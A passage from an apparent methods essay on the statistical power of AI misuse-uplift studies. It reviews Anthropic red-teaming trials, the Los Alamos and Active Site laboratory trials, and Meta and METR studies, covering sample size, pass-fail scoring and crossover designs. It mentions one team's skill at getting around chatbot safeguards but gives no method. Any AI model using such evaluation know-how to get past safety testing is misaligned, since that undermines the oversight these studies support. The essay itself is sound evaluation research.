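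If a participant had succeeded, the trial would have shown that someone with this training could write such a plan while using the model. Red-teamers look for the same kind of proof, and it can be enough to justify a safeguard. But it wouldn't have measured uplift, because the participant might have written an equally good plan without the model, and Anthropic describes no control arm for this trial. If 2 percent of such biologists could write an executable plan unaided, a group of ten would include at least one of them 18 percent of the time. If a company ran the trial on four models, with ten new participants each time, the chance of including at least one would rise to 55 percent.

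Anthropic tries to deal with this by requiring that the graders find the plan "substantially uplifted". The graders then have to guess what the participant would have done without the model, which a control arm would help estimate. The comparison with earlier models helps more because it serves as a rough control, though the participants and graders may differ between rounds.

For expert red-teaming of the same model, Anthropic used a much less sensitive rule. Over a dozen specialists rated the uplift from 0 to 4, and Anthropic would have treated scores of 4 from at least a third of them, and no fewer than three, as a meaningful sign of plausible CB-2 capability. None gave a 4, and the median was 2. This rule prevents a false alarm when one expert overrates the uplift, but it could also lead Anthropic to discount the one expert who had spotted something the others missed.

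The best performers don't always improve when the average does. In Anthropic's virology protocol trial, participants with Mythos Preview made fewer critical errors on average than those with an earlier model, but the best protocol in each group had two. (The 33 protocols in that trial came from 28 people and five runs of the model on its own.)

A control arm would make comparisons of the best performers more informative, but only if it were as large as the AI arm. If AI made no difference, the top performer in a trial with 12 people in the AI arm and six in the control arm would still come from the AI arm two-thirds of the time. Even with ten people in each arm, an unbroken run of top performers from the AI arm would have to include at least the top four to be significant at the one-sided 5 percent level.

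### The Los Alamos pilot

Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory make the fullest case for close observation. Their pilot, published in December 2025, had ten participants, all laboratory employees with no experience of biological lab work. Five had the internet and ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, and the other five had only the internet. Participants had to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein over three days, with each day's work depending on the day before. They worked separately while staff observed them, and those who failed could try again.

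| Outcome | Internet only | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

(The text of the paper mentions only one extra success in the internet arm on the second attempt, but the results for each participant show two, which fits the total.)

One-sided Fisher's tests of the three rows give P values of 0.26, 0.50 and 0.50. With five people per arm, only a gap of four or more people would have been significant at the 5 percent level. The second attempts are also hard to interpret because an expert gave brief guidance to participants who were stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues say that the results are consistent with uplift but that measuring it would take more people.

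The researchers learned more from watching the volunteers. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk. Some found the voice annoying or the interruptions distracting, and most ended up relying on text. The model also repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. ChatGPT o1 seemed to fix this, but its answers were so long that sifting through them slowed people down. These observations suggested a possible safeguard that a P value could not have: models could refuse to give specific instructions for operating common biology equipment.

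Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude from this experience that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies". They argue that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure. They want researchers to divide the work into segments that each participant can attempt even after failing the previous one, and to record the number and type of mistakes in each. They would give observations of how people use the AI as much weight as the numbers. Ideally, several observers would independently take notes on what participants do, without guessing at what they think or feel.

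The Active Site trial supports part of this argument, since its transcripts and notebooks revealed mistakes in the chatbots' advice that the main result couldn't show. Vaccaro and colleagues, who want very high power, also want studies of mechanisms, such as whether AI supplies missing information, speeds up work that people could do anyway, or suggests approaches people wouldn't have considered. Researchers who understood the mechanism could better predict how the next model would change uplift.

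The argument against hypothesis testing is less convincing. Variation between people is the reason to randomize and calculate a standard error, and it's still there if researchers don't calculate one. If one person with ChatGPT gets confused and another doesn't, an observer can describe both but can't tell which is more common. Romero-Severson and colleagues also say that regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer from these studies. That may be true of designers, but Anthropic relied partly on a small trial when it decided in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4 didn't need stricter protections.

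Their own rule of thumb for sample size requires far more than five people per arm. They suggest sizing the AI arm at about 1 divided by the chance that an attacker gives up after a failure. For a dedicated attacker with a 1 percent chance of giving up, that means at least 100 people to detect uplift that happens about 1 percent of the time.

The rule reflects the danger of persistence. Someone who has a 1 percent chance of success on each attempt, and a 1 percent chance of quitting after each failure, will eventually succeed about half the time. But 100 people making one attempt each aren't a good substitute for one person making 100 attempts, because that person would learn from mistakes or keep repeating the same one. And if 1 percent of people succeed, a group of 100 will include a success only 63 percent of the time. Raising that to 95 percent takes about 300 people.

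### Other ways to study high performers

A larger trial could compare the top of each arm directly, for example at the 90th percentile, the score that only one person in ten exceeds. The next table shows how many people different comparisons would need to detect the rare effect described earlier, in which AI raises the scores of 5 percent of users by 2 SD.

| Comparison | People per arm |
|---|---|
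| Average score | 1,720 |
| 90th percentile | 1,370 |
| 95th percentile | 1,040 |
| Share scoring more than 2 SD above the control average | 920 |

(These are illustrative calculations for two-sided tests at 5 percent with 80 percent power, using normal approximations and allowing for the wider spread in the AI arm.)

Choosing the right comparison nearly halves the number of people needed, but 920 per arm is still about 12 times as many as the Active Site trial had per arm. With 25 people per arm, the 90th percentile depends on the best two or three people in each. If AI helps everyone equally, comparing 90th percentiles takes about three times as many people as comparing averages, so researchers who guess wrong about who benefits will lose power.

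Recruiting likely high performers could reduce the required sample size far more. If a screening test raised the share of strong responders from 5 to 25 percent, the average gain would rise to 0.5 SD, and about 86 people per arm would be enough to detect it with the same statistical test and power. But it is hard to know whom to recruit. Hong and colleagues looked for traits that changed AI's effect, including nonverbal reasoning and prior experience with biology or AI, and found none. They could check only cell culture, because too few people had succeeded at the harder tasks.

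That search had little power either. Detecting a difference in AI's effect between two halves of a trial takes about four times as many people as detecting an effect of the same size in the whole trial. Participants who used AI more heavily didn't do significantly better at cell culture, but the odds ratio was 1.39 with a 95 percent interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so a strong link is still possible.

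Strong performers also tend to do well without AI. In Active Site's internet arm, participants with better nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at cell culture, so a trial of talented people needs an equally talented control arm. The strongest performers may have no room left for uplift. Anthropic reports that experts could consistently construct largely feasible catastrophic scenarios, so the best recruits may be people just below that level. In his post for METR, Righetti calls for pilot studies of expert uplift now, but warns that expert teams are harder to recruit than novices and that success is harder to define for novel research.

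A cheaper option is to start with a short test and then study the best participants for longer. Some of them will have scored well partly by luck, so their scores will tend to fall on later tasks. The top scorer among ten people is typically about 1.5 SD above the mean, but if scores on different tasks have a correlation of 0.5, that person will average only about 0.8 SD above the mean on the next task. Researchers should therefore use new tasks for the second stage and judge the participants by those scores alone. They should also randomly assign the selected people to work with or without AI, because otherwise the results will mainly reflect the participants' talent.

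### Selective reading of single cases

Some participant always performs best, so a researcher who wants an alarming or a reassuring story can usually find one. In the Los Alamos pilot, one person without AI and one person with ChatGPT both finished on the first attempt, but only the person without AI made the protein. Anyone who read only those two cases would conclude that ChatGPT was useless, but would get the opposite impression from another pair of participants.

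In the Active Site trial, four novices with AI completed all three core tasks, as did five without it. A detailed account of how chatbots had guided the first four would have been worrying, even though other novices succeeded without AI. In a study of ten people, one lucky participant may account for the entire result.

Researchers can limit this by deciding beforehand what counts as an outstanding performance. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, requires developers, for full credit, to say which scores would indicate a dangerous ability and whether they chose those scores before or after the test. It also asks them to say whether the examples they print are representative. The standard covers benchmarks, but both rules would suit uplift studies. A company that describes its best participant could also describe the best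 one in the control arm and, as Romero-Severson and colleagues did, publish every participant's result.

Blinding would help too. Graders could pick out the strongest performances from both arms before learning who had AI, and only then read the transcripts to see how those people succeeded. If a case still looks alarming, the company can add safeguards while it repeats the test on new people. It shouldn't count the original case when it analyzes the second study, because that case prompted the study.

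## Whether finer outcome scales recover power

The Active Site trial scheduled almost 24,000 hours of laboratory work, but its main comparison depended on nine successes. A novice who fell one step short of success counted the same as one who never started. If researchers scored how far each person got, they could learn more from the same number of people. The objection is that an incomplete virus doesn't harm anyone, so a finer scale may just measure something less important more precisely.

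### Floor and ceiling effects

A task has a floor effect when nearly everyone fails it and a ceiling effect when nearly everyone passes. In both cases, most participants would have had the same result with or without AI, so they provide little information about its effect. The table shows how many people a study needs when AI doubles the odds of success.

| Base rate | Success rate with AI | People per arm |
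|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,390 |
| 5% | 10% | 510 |
| 20% | 33% | 170 |
| 50% | 67% | 130 |
| 80% | 89% | 260 |
| 95% | 97% | 960 |

(These are illustrative calculations for two-sided tests at 5 percent with 80 percent power, using the normal curve.)

When success is rare, the precision of a risk ratio depends mainly on the number of successes. A trial with 1,000 people per arm and a 1 percent success rate in both arms has ten successes per arm, as does a trial with 100 people per arm and a 10 percent success rate. The 95 percent interval for the risk ratio runs from about 0.4 to 2.4 in the large trial and from about 0.4 to 2.3 in the small one, because the harder task offsets the benefit of the extra 900 people per arm.

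### What a pass mark costs

Researchers can also create a floor themselves by turning a score into pass or fail. Suppose scores follow a normal curve with an SD of 1, and AI raises everyone's score by the same small amount. The share of the information that survives the cut is:

information kept = (height of the curve at the pass mark)² / (share who pass × share who fail)

The height of the normal curve at the pass mark shows how many people are close enough for a small improvement to carry them over it. The denominator, p(1 − p), measures the noise in the pass rate, where p is the share of people who pass. With the pass mark at the median, the height is 0.399 and the denominator is 0.25, so scoring only pass or fail keeps 0.399² / 0.25, or about 64 percent, of the information in the full scores.

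| Share who pass without AI | Information kept | People needed to match 100 with full scores |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 157 |
| 20% | 49% | 204 |
| 10% | 34% | 292 |
| 5% | 22% | 447 |
| 2% | 12% | 836 |

*Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026), a survey of how accurate people need AI tools to be, similarly estimates that reducing a five-point scale to two categories often multiplies the required sample size by 1.5 to 2. *Understanding the effects of dichotomization of continuous outcomes on geostatistical inference* (2020), which concerns disease mapping, also finds that the loss from dichotomizing is greatest when prevalence is close to 0 or 100 percent.

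For decades, medical researchers have made the mistake of reducing outcomes to pass or fail. *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (van Zwet, 2026) describes a study of 21,435 clinical trials, two-thirds of which had a pass-or-fail outcome. Those trials had more participants on average than the trials with numerical outcomes, but larger standard errors and fewer significant results.

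It is better to test for an effect on the full scale, then judge separately whether it is large enough to matter. This holds even when the final decision is yes or no, which is a common defense of two-category outcomes. One reader of van Zwet's post answered that defense by noting that a track coach either picks a runner or doesn't, but still wouldn't want a stopwatch that showed only "fast" or "slow". Snapinn and Jiang (2007), in *Responder analyses and the assessment of a clinically relevant treatment effect*, criticize drug trials that sort patients into responders and non-responders to show that an effect is large enough to matter.

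Some outcomes really are binary, though. *Disappointing dichotomies* (Senn, 2003) gives the examples of whether an infection is cured and whether a cancer patient is alive. Whether an attacker ends up with a working weapon is arguably another.

The percentages in the table also assume that AI helps everyone equally. A high pass mark discards information about typical users, but it can work better than comparing averages when AI greatly helps only a few people, as in the earlier example.

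### Partial progress in the Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues preregistered a milestone for each task, an easier standard than full success. The table shows how many people met each standard, out of 76 in the internet arm and 77 in the AI arm.

| Task | Milestone, internet | Milestone, AI | Success, internet | Success, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 49 | 58 | 42 | 53 |
| Assembling DNA | 18 | 22 | 14 | 12 |
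| Producing a virus | 10 | 10 | 9 | 14 |
| Measuring RNA | 7 | 14 | 5 | 8 |

None of the differences in milestones was significant (one-sided Fisher's exact tests at 5 percent). Hong and colleagues then divided the four tasks into 22 steps, starting with participants reporting that they had begun. More of the AI arm than the other arm reached each step, except for finishing the DNA task.

Treating the steps as 22 independent coin flips would repeat Marcus's mistake, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task also counts at the first four. If the steps within each task were perfectly correlated, and the tasks had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the AI arm would lead on every step by chance one time in five. The steps are less correlated than that, so the real probability is lower.

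Ordinal regression handles this better, because each person contributes only one result per task, the furthest step they reached. "Ordinal" means that the steps have an order but the distances between them have no fixed size. Hong and colleagues used this model for each task:

log odds of getting at least as far as step k = baseline for step k + AI effect

The baseline differs from step to step because fewer people reach the later ones. The AI effect is the same at every step, and converting it from the log scale gives an odds ratio. The posterior probability that AI helped ranged from 81 to 96 percent across the four tasks. With vague priors, these probabilities correspond roughly to one-sided P values between 0.19 and 0.04, so none would be significant after a Bonferroni correction for four tasks. They are some evidence of a benefit, but much weaker evidence than "21 of 22" suggests.

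The gain in power can still be large. Suppose 40 percent of people never start a task, 5 percent finish it, and the rest stop at one of three successive steps (25, 15 and 15 percent). Detecting a doubling of the odds takes about 400 people per arm with a pass-or-fail outcome and only about 80 with ordinal regression (one-sided test at 5 percent, 80 percent power).

That saving depends on AI improving the odds equally at every step, which is called the proportional odds assumption. In the DNA task, the odds ratio was about 1.3 for the milestone and 0.8 for full success. A model with one AI effect averages the two, so it can credit AI with helping people finish when the help came only at the start. (The counts are small enough for chance to explain the difference.)

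### How soon people succeeded

Researchers can also compare how long people took to succeed. Hong and colleagues calculated the average number of days people took to grow cells, counting those who never succeeded as taking the whole follow-up period of about 53 days. The average was 33.3 days with AI and 39.3 without it, a difference of 6 days (95 percent interval 1 to 11, P = 0.02). The difference in how many people succeeded had narrowly missed significance (P = 0.059).

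This was the only significant difference in average time among the five tasks and the core sequence, and it would not remain significant after correction for six comparisons. The method also assumes that people who dropped out would have succeeded at the same rate as similar people who stayed. Participants could also work on several tasks at once, so a person might finish one sooner by neglecting another. Hong and colleagues therefore treat the times as a sign of general efficiency.

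Timing does little for a task that hardly anyone completes. For two equal arms, the usual formula is:

successes needed in total = 4 × (z for alpha + z for power)² / (log of the speed ratio)²

The speed ratio compares the rates at which people who haven't yet succeeded go on to succeed in each group. A one-sided test at the 5 percent level needs about 52 successes to have 80 percent power to detect a doubled rate. The trial had 95 successes at growing cells but only nine at the core sequence. With nine successes, the rate would have to be about five times as high to be detected with the same power.

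### Whether partial progress counts

Hong and colleagues argue that people who get further are more likely to finish eventually. An eight-week limit is arbitrary, and a determined attacker could keep going. If AI reliably gets people past the early obstacles, some of them may succeed after the eight weeks are over.

This argument is strongest for steps that people must complete and that measure real progress. Some of the 22 steps were much weaker, giving people credit for saying they had started or for requesting materials, even the wrong ones. The AI arm made its first requests for the DNA task sooner, but requested the correct materials at a similar rate. Even credit for a correct request could mislead, since Rodriguez and colleagues found that nearly half the people who received it were still going wrong at their last attempt.

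The milestone counts give mixed support for finer outcome scales. In the internet arm, 14 of the 18 people who reached the DNA milestone went on to succeed, compared with 12 of 22 in the AI arm. AI may have helped more people get started without helping more of them finish. In the virus task, more people in the AI arm succeeded than reached the milestone, because the milestone and the success criterion measured different properties of the sample. Researchers who want to treat partial progress as evidence of danger should first show that it predicts success, ideally in a pilot that gives people enough time to finish.

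A compromise is to keep the pass mark as the definition of success but use the underlying scores to estimate how many people pass. Medical statisticians call this the augmented binary method, and it can add as much power as a sample over 30 percent larger would. The method needs a continuous measurement behind the pass mark, such as the amount of virus produced, and a reasonable model of how those measurements vary.

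### A clear effect on computer-based tasks

The study by Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity group SecureBio and two universities, is the usual contrast to the Active Site trial. It had 57 novices and eight sets of tasks. Ten of the novices, with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, answered questions from six of the sets over two months, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. The other 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, were randomly assigned to an arm and usually did one long task each.

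The question sets covered laboratory methods, virology troubleshooting, human pathogens and general science, with time limits of 1.5 to 6 hours per question. The long tasks were three coding problems of up to 5 hours and a virology design problem of up to 13 hours. People in the AI arm could combine several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude. Everyone submitted a best guess every 30 minutes. Scores with AI rose over time on most sets, while scores without AI hardly changed.

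AI users did better on seven of the eight sets. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets that had an expert comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The table gives some of the results.

| Task | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Practical virology questions | 5% | 28% |
| Questions on human pathogens | 10% | 41% |
| Coding task with the largest gain | 17% | 78% |
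| Coding task at the floor | 0% | 0% |
| Virology design task | 58% | 53% |

Nobody scored any points on one task, so it can't show whether AI helps. No task was at the ceiling, though the AI arm came fairly close on one coding problem.

The headline ratio of 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) in Zhang and colleagues' paper is almost certainly an odds ratio. They label its interval that way, and they report that accuracy rose from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, a ratio of about 3.5. From a base rate of 20 percent, an odds ratio of 4.16 would mean a success rate of 51 percent with AI, not the 83 percent that a ratio of success rates would give. A pass-or-fail study with 25 people per arm would therefore be too small to detect the effect reliably.

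The scoring rule also affects the size of the ratio. On several sets, people had to pick out every correct statement from a list, and they got no credit for a question if they made any mistake. Suppose a question has six statements, and AI raises the chance of judging each one correctly from 60 to 80 percent. The chance of getting all six right then rises from about 5 percent (0.6⁶) to 26 percent (0.8⁶), so a 1.3-fold improvement per statement becomes a 5.6-fold improvement per question. Zhang and colleagues also gave partial credit by counting how many changes an answer needed to become correct, and AI users did better on that measure too.

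### Why the two studies differ

A more sensitive scale explains little of the difference. Most of the questions in the Zhang study were marked right or wrong, and the virology design task, graded on a detailed rubric with partial credit, was the one that showed no benefit. The Active Site trial also had about twice as many results to analyze as the question sets.

The Active Site trial would probably have detected an effect as large as Zhang's. Multiplying the odds of success by 4.16 would have raised the success rate on the core sequence from 6.6 to about 23 percent, and the trial had more than 80 percent power to detect that increase (one-sided Fisher's exact test at 5 percent). The odds ratios on its five separate tasks were only about 0.8 to 1.8. People in both studies used AI models from roughly the same period, so the models don't explain the difference either.

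The difference in tasks is a better explanation. A novice can paste a written question into a chatbot and submit its answer, and about 80 percent of AI users in the Zhang study asked for direct answers at least once. In a laboratory, the novice still has to carry out the chatbot's instructions. The control arms may also have differed, since most people answering questions in the Zhang study were not rewarded for good answers, and those without AI may have given up early.

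The division between knowledge and manual skill isn't that neat, however. Growing cells was supposed to depend on skills that people learn by watching others, yet it showed the clearest benefit from AI of any laboratory task. Assembling DNA depended more on information, but AI users did slightly worse at it because the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials. The accuracy of mid-2025 models on a task may have mattered as much as whether the task required manual skill.

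The virology design task adds a little evidence. Participants received the key scientific paper at the start, so the AI had less to contribute. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the benefit. That is plausible, but only about 15 people did the task. With seven or eight in each arm, a two-sided t test at the 5 percent level has 80 percent power only for effects of about 1.5 SD or more.

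### Rubrics and graders

A detailed rubric doesn't help much if an early mistake blocks all the later points. Suppose a task has five steps, and 70 percent of the people who reach each of the first four steps pass it. Only 0.7⁴, or 24 percent, reach the fifth. In a study with 77 people per arm, only about 18 per arm would show whether AI helps with the last step.

Comparing only those 18 would also undo the randomization. If AI gets weaker participants through the early steps, the people who reach the last step in the AI arm will be less able on average than those in the control arm, which can hide a real benefit. Researchers can avoid this by giving everyone correct starting materials for each step. Hong and colleagues partly did this by supplying ready-made DNA for the virus task, but participants still had to grow their own cells. However, a study that supplies the materials for each step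 no longer tests whether anyone could complete the whole project.

Finer scores often need human graders, whose disagreements add noise. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation that reflects real differences in performance. If it is 0.5, the study needs twice as many people as it would with perfect grading. Averaging the scores of two independent graders raises the reliability to 0.67, and averaging three raises it to 0.75. A noisy score can still be better than a perfectly measured pass/fail result. A pass mark that only the top tenth reach keeps 34 percent of the information in the full score, so a grader's score is more informative if its reliability is above about 0.34.

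Adding graders doesn't remove a bias they all share. Answers from AI users in the Zhang study were about 38 words longer on average, after statistical adjustment, and slightly less clear. If graders reward length, a sensitive scale will detect the effect of longer answers as readily as uplift. An objective test, such as checking a DNA sequence, avoids this problem even if it gives only a pass or fail.

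### Ratios and task difficulty

Partial credit also changes what a ratio means. If average scores are 2 points without AI and 4 with it, uplift is twofold. Adding five easy points that everyone earns raises the scores to 7 and 9, which reduces the uplift to about 1.3-fold. The difference in SD units stays the same, so it is a safer way to compare rubrics.

Near the floor, the ratio depends on very few correct answers. In the Zhang study, the practical virology set had 60 questions, with two people assigned to each. If half of those 120 answers came from people without AI, their 5 percent accuracy is about three correct answers. One more correct answer from this group would have lowered the ratio from 5.4 to about 4, and one fewer would have raised it to about 8.

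A pilot can show whether a task is too hard or too easy before the main study. Estimating a base rate of 20 percent to within 10 percentage points takes about 60 people, but a much smaller pilot can detect a floor effect, where almost everyone fails. If only 5 percent of people can do a task, a pilot of ten will have at most one success 91 percent of the time. If 40 percent can do it, a pilot of ten will have so few successes only 5 percent of the time. Hong and colleagues, whose own pilots gave overly optimistic results, recommend larger ones. On the second day of their trial, they had to add an easier standard for the pipetting warm-up because so few people were passing, and nobody could move on without passing.

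Making a task easier raises power but can remove the obstacle that would have stopped an attacker. Researchers could instead include tasks of varying difficulty, so that at least one is likely to have a useful base rate, and keep the hardest one even if almost everyone fails it. They would still need to name one main outcome in advance.

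## Whether design and adjustment can stand in for participants

Finer scores give more information about each attempt, but much of the noise in a small study comes from differences between people. Researchers can remove part of this noise by balancing the arms, adjusting for skill in the analysis, or testing each person both with and without AI.

### Balancing the arms

Suppose ten of the 20 novices in the invented study can program, and programmers score 2 points higher on average, whatever tools they have. Simple random assignment puts at least seven of the ten in the same arm about 18 percent of the time. That creates a gap of 0.8 points or more between the arms even if the chatbot has no effect.

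Stratified assignment prevents this. Researchers first sort people into groups called strata, then randomize separately within each group, usually in small blocks. In a block of four programmers, for example, two get the chatbot and two don't. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends blocks within strata for trials with fewer than 500 people. It also recommends measuring everyone's AI literacy and expertise beforehand.

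The gain from stratifying depends on how well the strata predict scores. If half the participants are programmers and they score one SD higher than the rest, programming accounts for 25 percent of the variance, and removing that variance reduces the number of participants needed by about a quarter. If they score half an SD higher, programming accounts for only 6 percent.

Researchers also have to account for the strata in the analysis, because an ordinary t test still counts the variance that stratification removed. If an unstratified trial would detect an effect 80 percent of the time, strata that explain 25 percent of the variance raise the power to 90 percent when the analysis accounts for them, but only to 83 percent with the ordinary test (two-sided, alpha 5 percent, normal approximation).

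A small study can't balance many traits at once, because three yes-or-no traits already make eight strata, or two or three people per stratum in a study of 20. In a large trial, chance evens out most imbalances, and adjusting for a trait afterward works almost as well as stratifying by it. Stratification also does nothing about traits that nobody measured. The highest-scoring team in RAND's study stood out for knowing how to get around chatbots' safeguards, a skill planners might easily not have thought to ask about.

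### Adjusting for a pre-test

Covariate adjustment uses a trait measured before the study, called a covariate, to explain some of the differences in scores. A pre-test of relevant skill is a natural choice. The method has three steps:

1. Give everyone the pre-test before assigning them to arms.
2. After the main task, fit a regression that predicts each person's score from their pre-test and their arm.
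3. Take the difference between the arms from that regression. It compares people who had the same pre-test score.

The noise that remains is:

variance after adjustment = variance before × (1 − R²)

R² is the share of the variance that the covariates explain. For a single pre-test, it is the square of the correlation between the pre-test and the main score. A pre-test that explains half the variance halves the number of participants needed.

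| Correlation with main score | Variance explained | People needed to match 100 without a pre-test | Minimum detectable effect, 25 per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100 | 0.81 SD |
| 0.3 | 9% | 91 | 0.77 SD |
| 0.5 | 25% | 75 | 0.70 SD |
| 0.7 | 49% | 51 | 0.58 SD |
| 0.9 | 81% | 19 | 0.35 SD |

(These are illustrative calculations for two-sided tests at 5 percent with 80 percent power. They leave out the small cost of estimating the regression.)

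With 25 people per arm, even a pre-test with a correlation of 0.7 leaves the study unable to detect a medium effect reliably.

Small AI uplift studies fall far short of the precision that other fields expect, as a recent persuasion experiment shows. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to talk Americans out of economic misconceptions, after warning some of them that the model was biased against their party. To detect an effect of 0.15 SD with 90 percent power, they planned for 500 people per arm, even assuming that covariates would explain half the variance. Without covariates, they would have needed about 930 per arm.

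The assumption was too optimistic. The final model, which included participants' earlier agreement with the misconception, explained only 15.6 percent of the variance. With that R², the 2,144 participants in four arms gave about 76 percent power for the planned effect instead of 90 percent (two-sided, alpha 5 percent). The strongest warning reduced persuasion by 28 percent, an effect of 0.22 SD, so the study still detected it.

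The R² was probably low partly because the experiment included only people who already agreed with the misconception at least moderately, so their earlier answers didn't differ much. Uplift studies may have the same problem. If a trial accepts only novices, most of them will do badly on a test of laboratory knowledge, and their scores will do little to predict who succeeds. A test of general reasoning or of skill at using chatbots might predict success better.

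### Small arms and rare successes

Every covariate also costs some precision, because the regression has to estimate its effect from the same few people. On average, adjustment improves precision only if:

variance explained > number of covariates / (number of participants − 3)

In a study of 20 people, adjusting for one covariate improves precision only if it explains more than 6 percent of the variance in the outcome, and adjusting for five helps only if together they explain more than 29 percent. In a trial the size of Active Site's, five covariates would need to explain only about 3 percent. These figures assume that the covariates are normally distributed.

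Researchers can't tell whether covariates help by how well the regression fits. Among 20 people, five covariates unrelated to the task would appear to explain about a quarter of the variance by chance. In a very small study, it is usually best to adjust for one strong covariate or none.

They should also choose covariates before seeing the results, since ten candidates can be combined in 1,024 ways. Instead of fixing the list in advance, they can fix the procedure for choosing it. DiGiuseppe and Robison preregistered an algorithm to pick extra covariates, then left those covariates out of their main models because they improved precision only marginally. Researchers should use only traits measured before assignment. If AI saves people time, adjusting for hours worked after assignment could remove part of the real uplift.

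The benefit of a pre-test is much smaller when few participants succeed. Suppose 5 percent of participants complete a task, and a pre-test places all of them in the top half. Success rates are then 10 percent in the top half and zero in the bottom half. The pre-test explains only about 5 percent of the variance in success, because nine out of ten people in the top half still fail. If half of all participants succeeded, placing them all in the top half would explain all the variance. At a base rate of 5 percent, the pre-test would have to place all the successes in the top tenth to explain nearly half the variance.

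Adjustment therefore helps little in a trial like Active Site's, which had nine successes on its main outcome. Nine successes are also too few to estimate the effects of several covariates with any confidence.

### Comparing people with themselves

In a within-participant design, or crossover, each person does one task with AI and another without it. A strong participant then raises both averages, so most of the differences in skill cancel out. For n people, the variance of the average difference is:

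variance = 2 × SD² × (1 − ρ) / n

Here ρ is the correlation between one person's scores on the two tasks. If the 20 people in the invented study each did two equally hard tasks, with an SD of 2 points and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the estimated effect would be 2 × 4 × 0.5 / 20, or 0.2. The standard error would be 0.45 points, half the figure for two arms of ten. The minimum detectable effect would also halve, from 1.32 to 0.66 SD (two-sided t test, alpha 5 percent, 80 percent power). Two separate arms would need about 74 people in total to detect an effect that small.

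The number of attempts falls by less than the number of participants. Twenty people doing two tasks each make 40 attempts, compared with 74 in the larger study. In a laboratory trial that already takes eight weeks, a second round might be harder to arrange than extra participants.

The bigger problem is carry-over. In a drug trial, researchers can wait for the first drug to leave the body before giving the second. But a participant who has learned a technique from a chatbot can't unlearn it before attempting the next task without the chatbot.

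Order also matters because people may do better on the second task after practice, or worse because they're tired. Researchers can deal with this by randomly choosing half the participants to use AI first. Suppose true uplift is 2 points, practice adds 1 point to the second task, and people who used AI first keep 1 point of its benefit after they lose access (carry-over). Those who start with AI show no difference between their two scores (2 − 1 − 1 = 0), and those who start without it score 3 points higher with AI (2 + 1). The average is 1.5 points, because the practice effect cancels out but carry-over lowers the estimate by a quarter. If people kept the whole benefit of the AI, the study would find only half the true uplift.

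In misuse research, that error makes a model look safer than it is, and recruiting more people doesn't correct it. Researchers could analyze only the first task, before anything has carried over, but that would leave two arms of ten people. A statistical test for carry-over doesn't help much either, because it has to compare the people who used AI first with those who used it second. With ten in each group, it would reliably detect only a carry-over of about 2.3 SD (4.6 points) or larger.

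Choosing two tasks that require different knowledge reduces carry-over, but it probably also lowers the correlation between each person's two scores. The design is efficient because of that correlation.

### Meta's cybersecurity study

Meta used a within-participant design in 2024 to test whether its Llama 3 405B model helped people carry out cyberattacks. It recruited 62 of its own employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half novices. Each participant first attempted a simulated hacking challenge with only the internet, then a different challenge of similar difficulty with the internet and the model. Meta compared how many phases of the attack participants completed and found no significant uplift for either group.

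With 62 people and a correlation of 0.5 between their scores on the two challenges, a study like this has a minimum detectable effect of about 0.36 SD (two-sided t test, alpha 5 percent, 80 percent power). Splitting the same people into two separate arms of 31 would raise it to 0.72 SD. In theory, then, it was one of the more powerful misuse studies.

But everyone used the model second, so its effect can't be separated from the effect of practice or from any difference between the challenges. If the model were useless and practice alone raised scores by 0.25 SD, a study of this size would report significant uplift about half the time. A second challenge that was harder by the same amount could completely hide a real uplift of 0.25 SD. Vaccaro and colleagues list small samples and missing control conditions among the weaknesses of existing studies by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

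The fixed order had one advantage, which was that volunteers couldn't carry knowledge from the model into the challenge they did without it. Meta could have kept that advantage by giving half the volunteers no model in either round and using the first challenge as a pre-test. With 31 people in each group and the same correlation, the minimum detectable effect would have been about 0.63 SD. That is much worse than 0.36 SD, but the comparison would have avoided the practice problem.

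### Randomizing tasks in METR's developer trial

A study can go further and have each person do many tasks. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a METR study, used this design with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with AI forbidden.

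METR randomized tasks rather than developers, so it could compare each developer's work with and without AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a 95 percent interval from 2 to 39 percent. If METR had randomized the developers, it would have had arms of eight, which could have detected only differences of about 1.5 SD or more in the developers' averages.

Adjustment also helped. Before each coin flip, the developer forecast how long the task would take with AI and without it. Developers were wrong about AI, which they expected to cut their time by 24 percent, but they had a good idea of which tasks would be long. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.59 for tasks without AI and 0.64 for tasks with it. Taking the lower figure, the forecasts explained about 35 percent of the variance, which is worth roughly 130 extra tasks. (This assumes a similar correlation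 on the logarithmic scale that the analysis used.)

Adjusting for the forecasts also corrected for a chance imbalance in the random assignment. The tasks with AI allowed were a little harder, and were forecast to take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others. Without the adjustment, the estimated slowdown would have been 34 percent instead of 19.

An uplift study could collect similar forecasts from its participants with very little effort, though novices may be worse than experienced programmers at judging which tasks will be hard.

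### Why more tasks can't replace people

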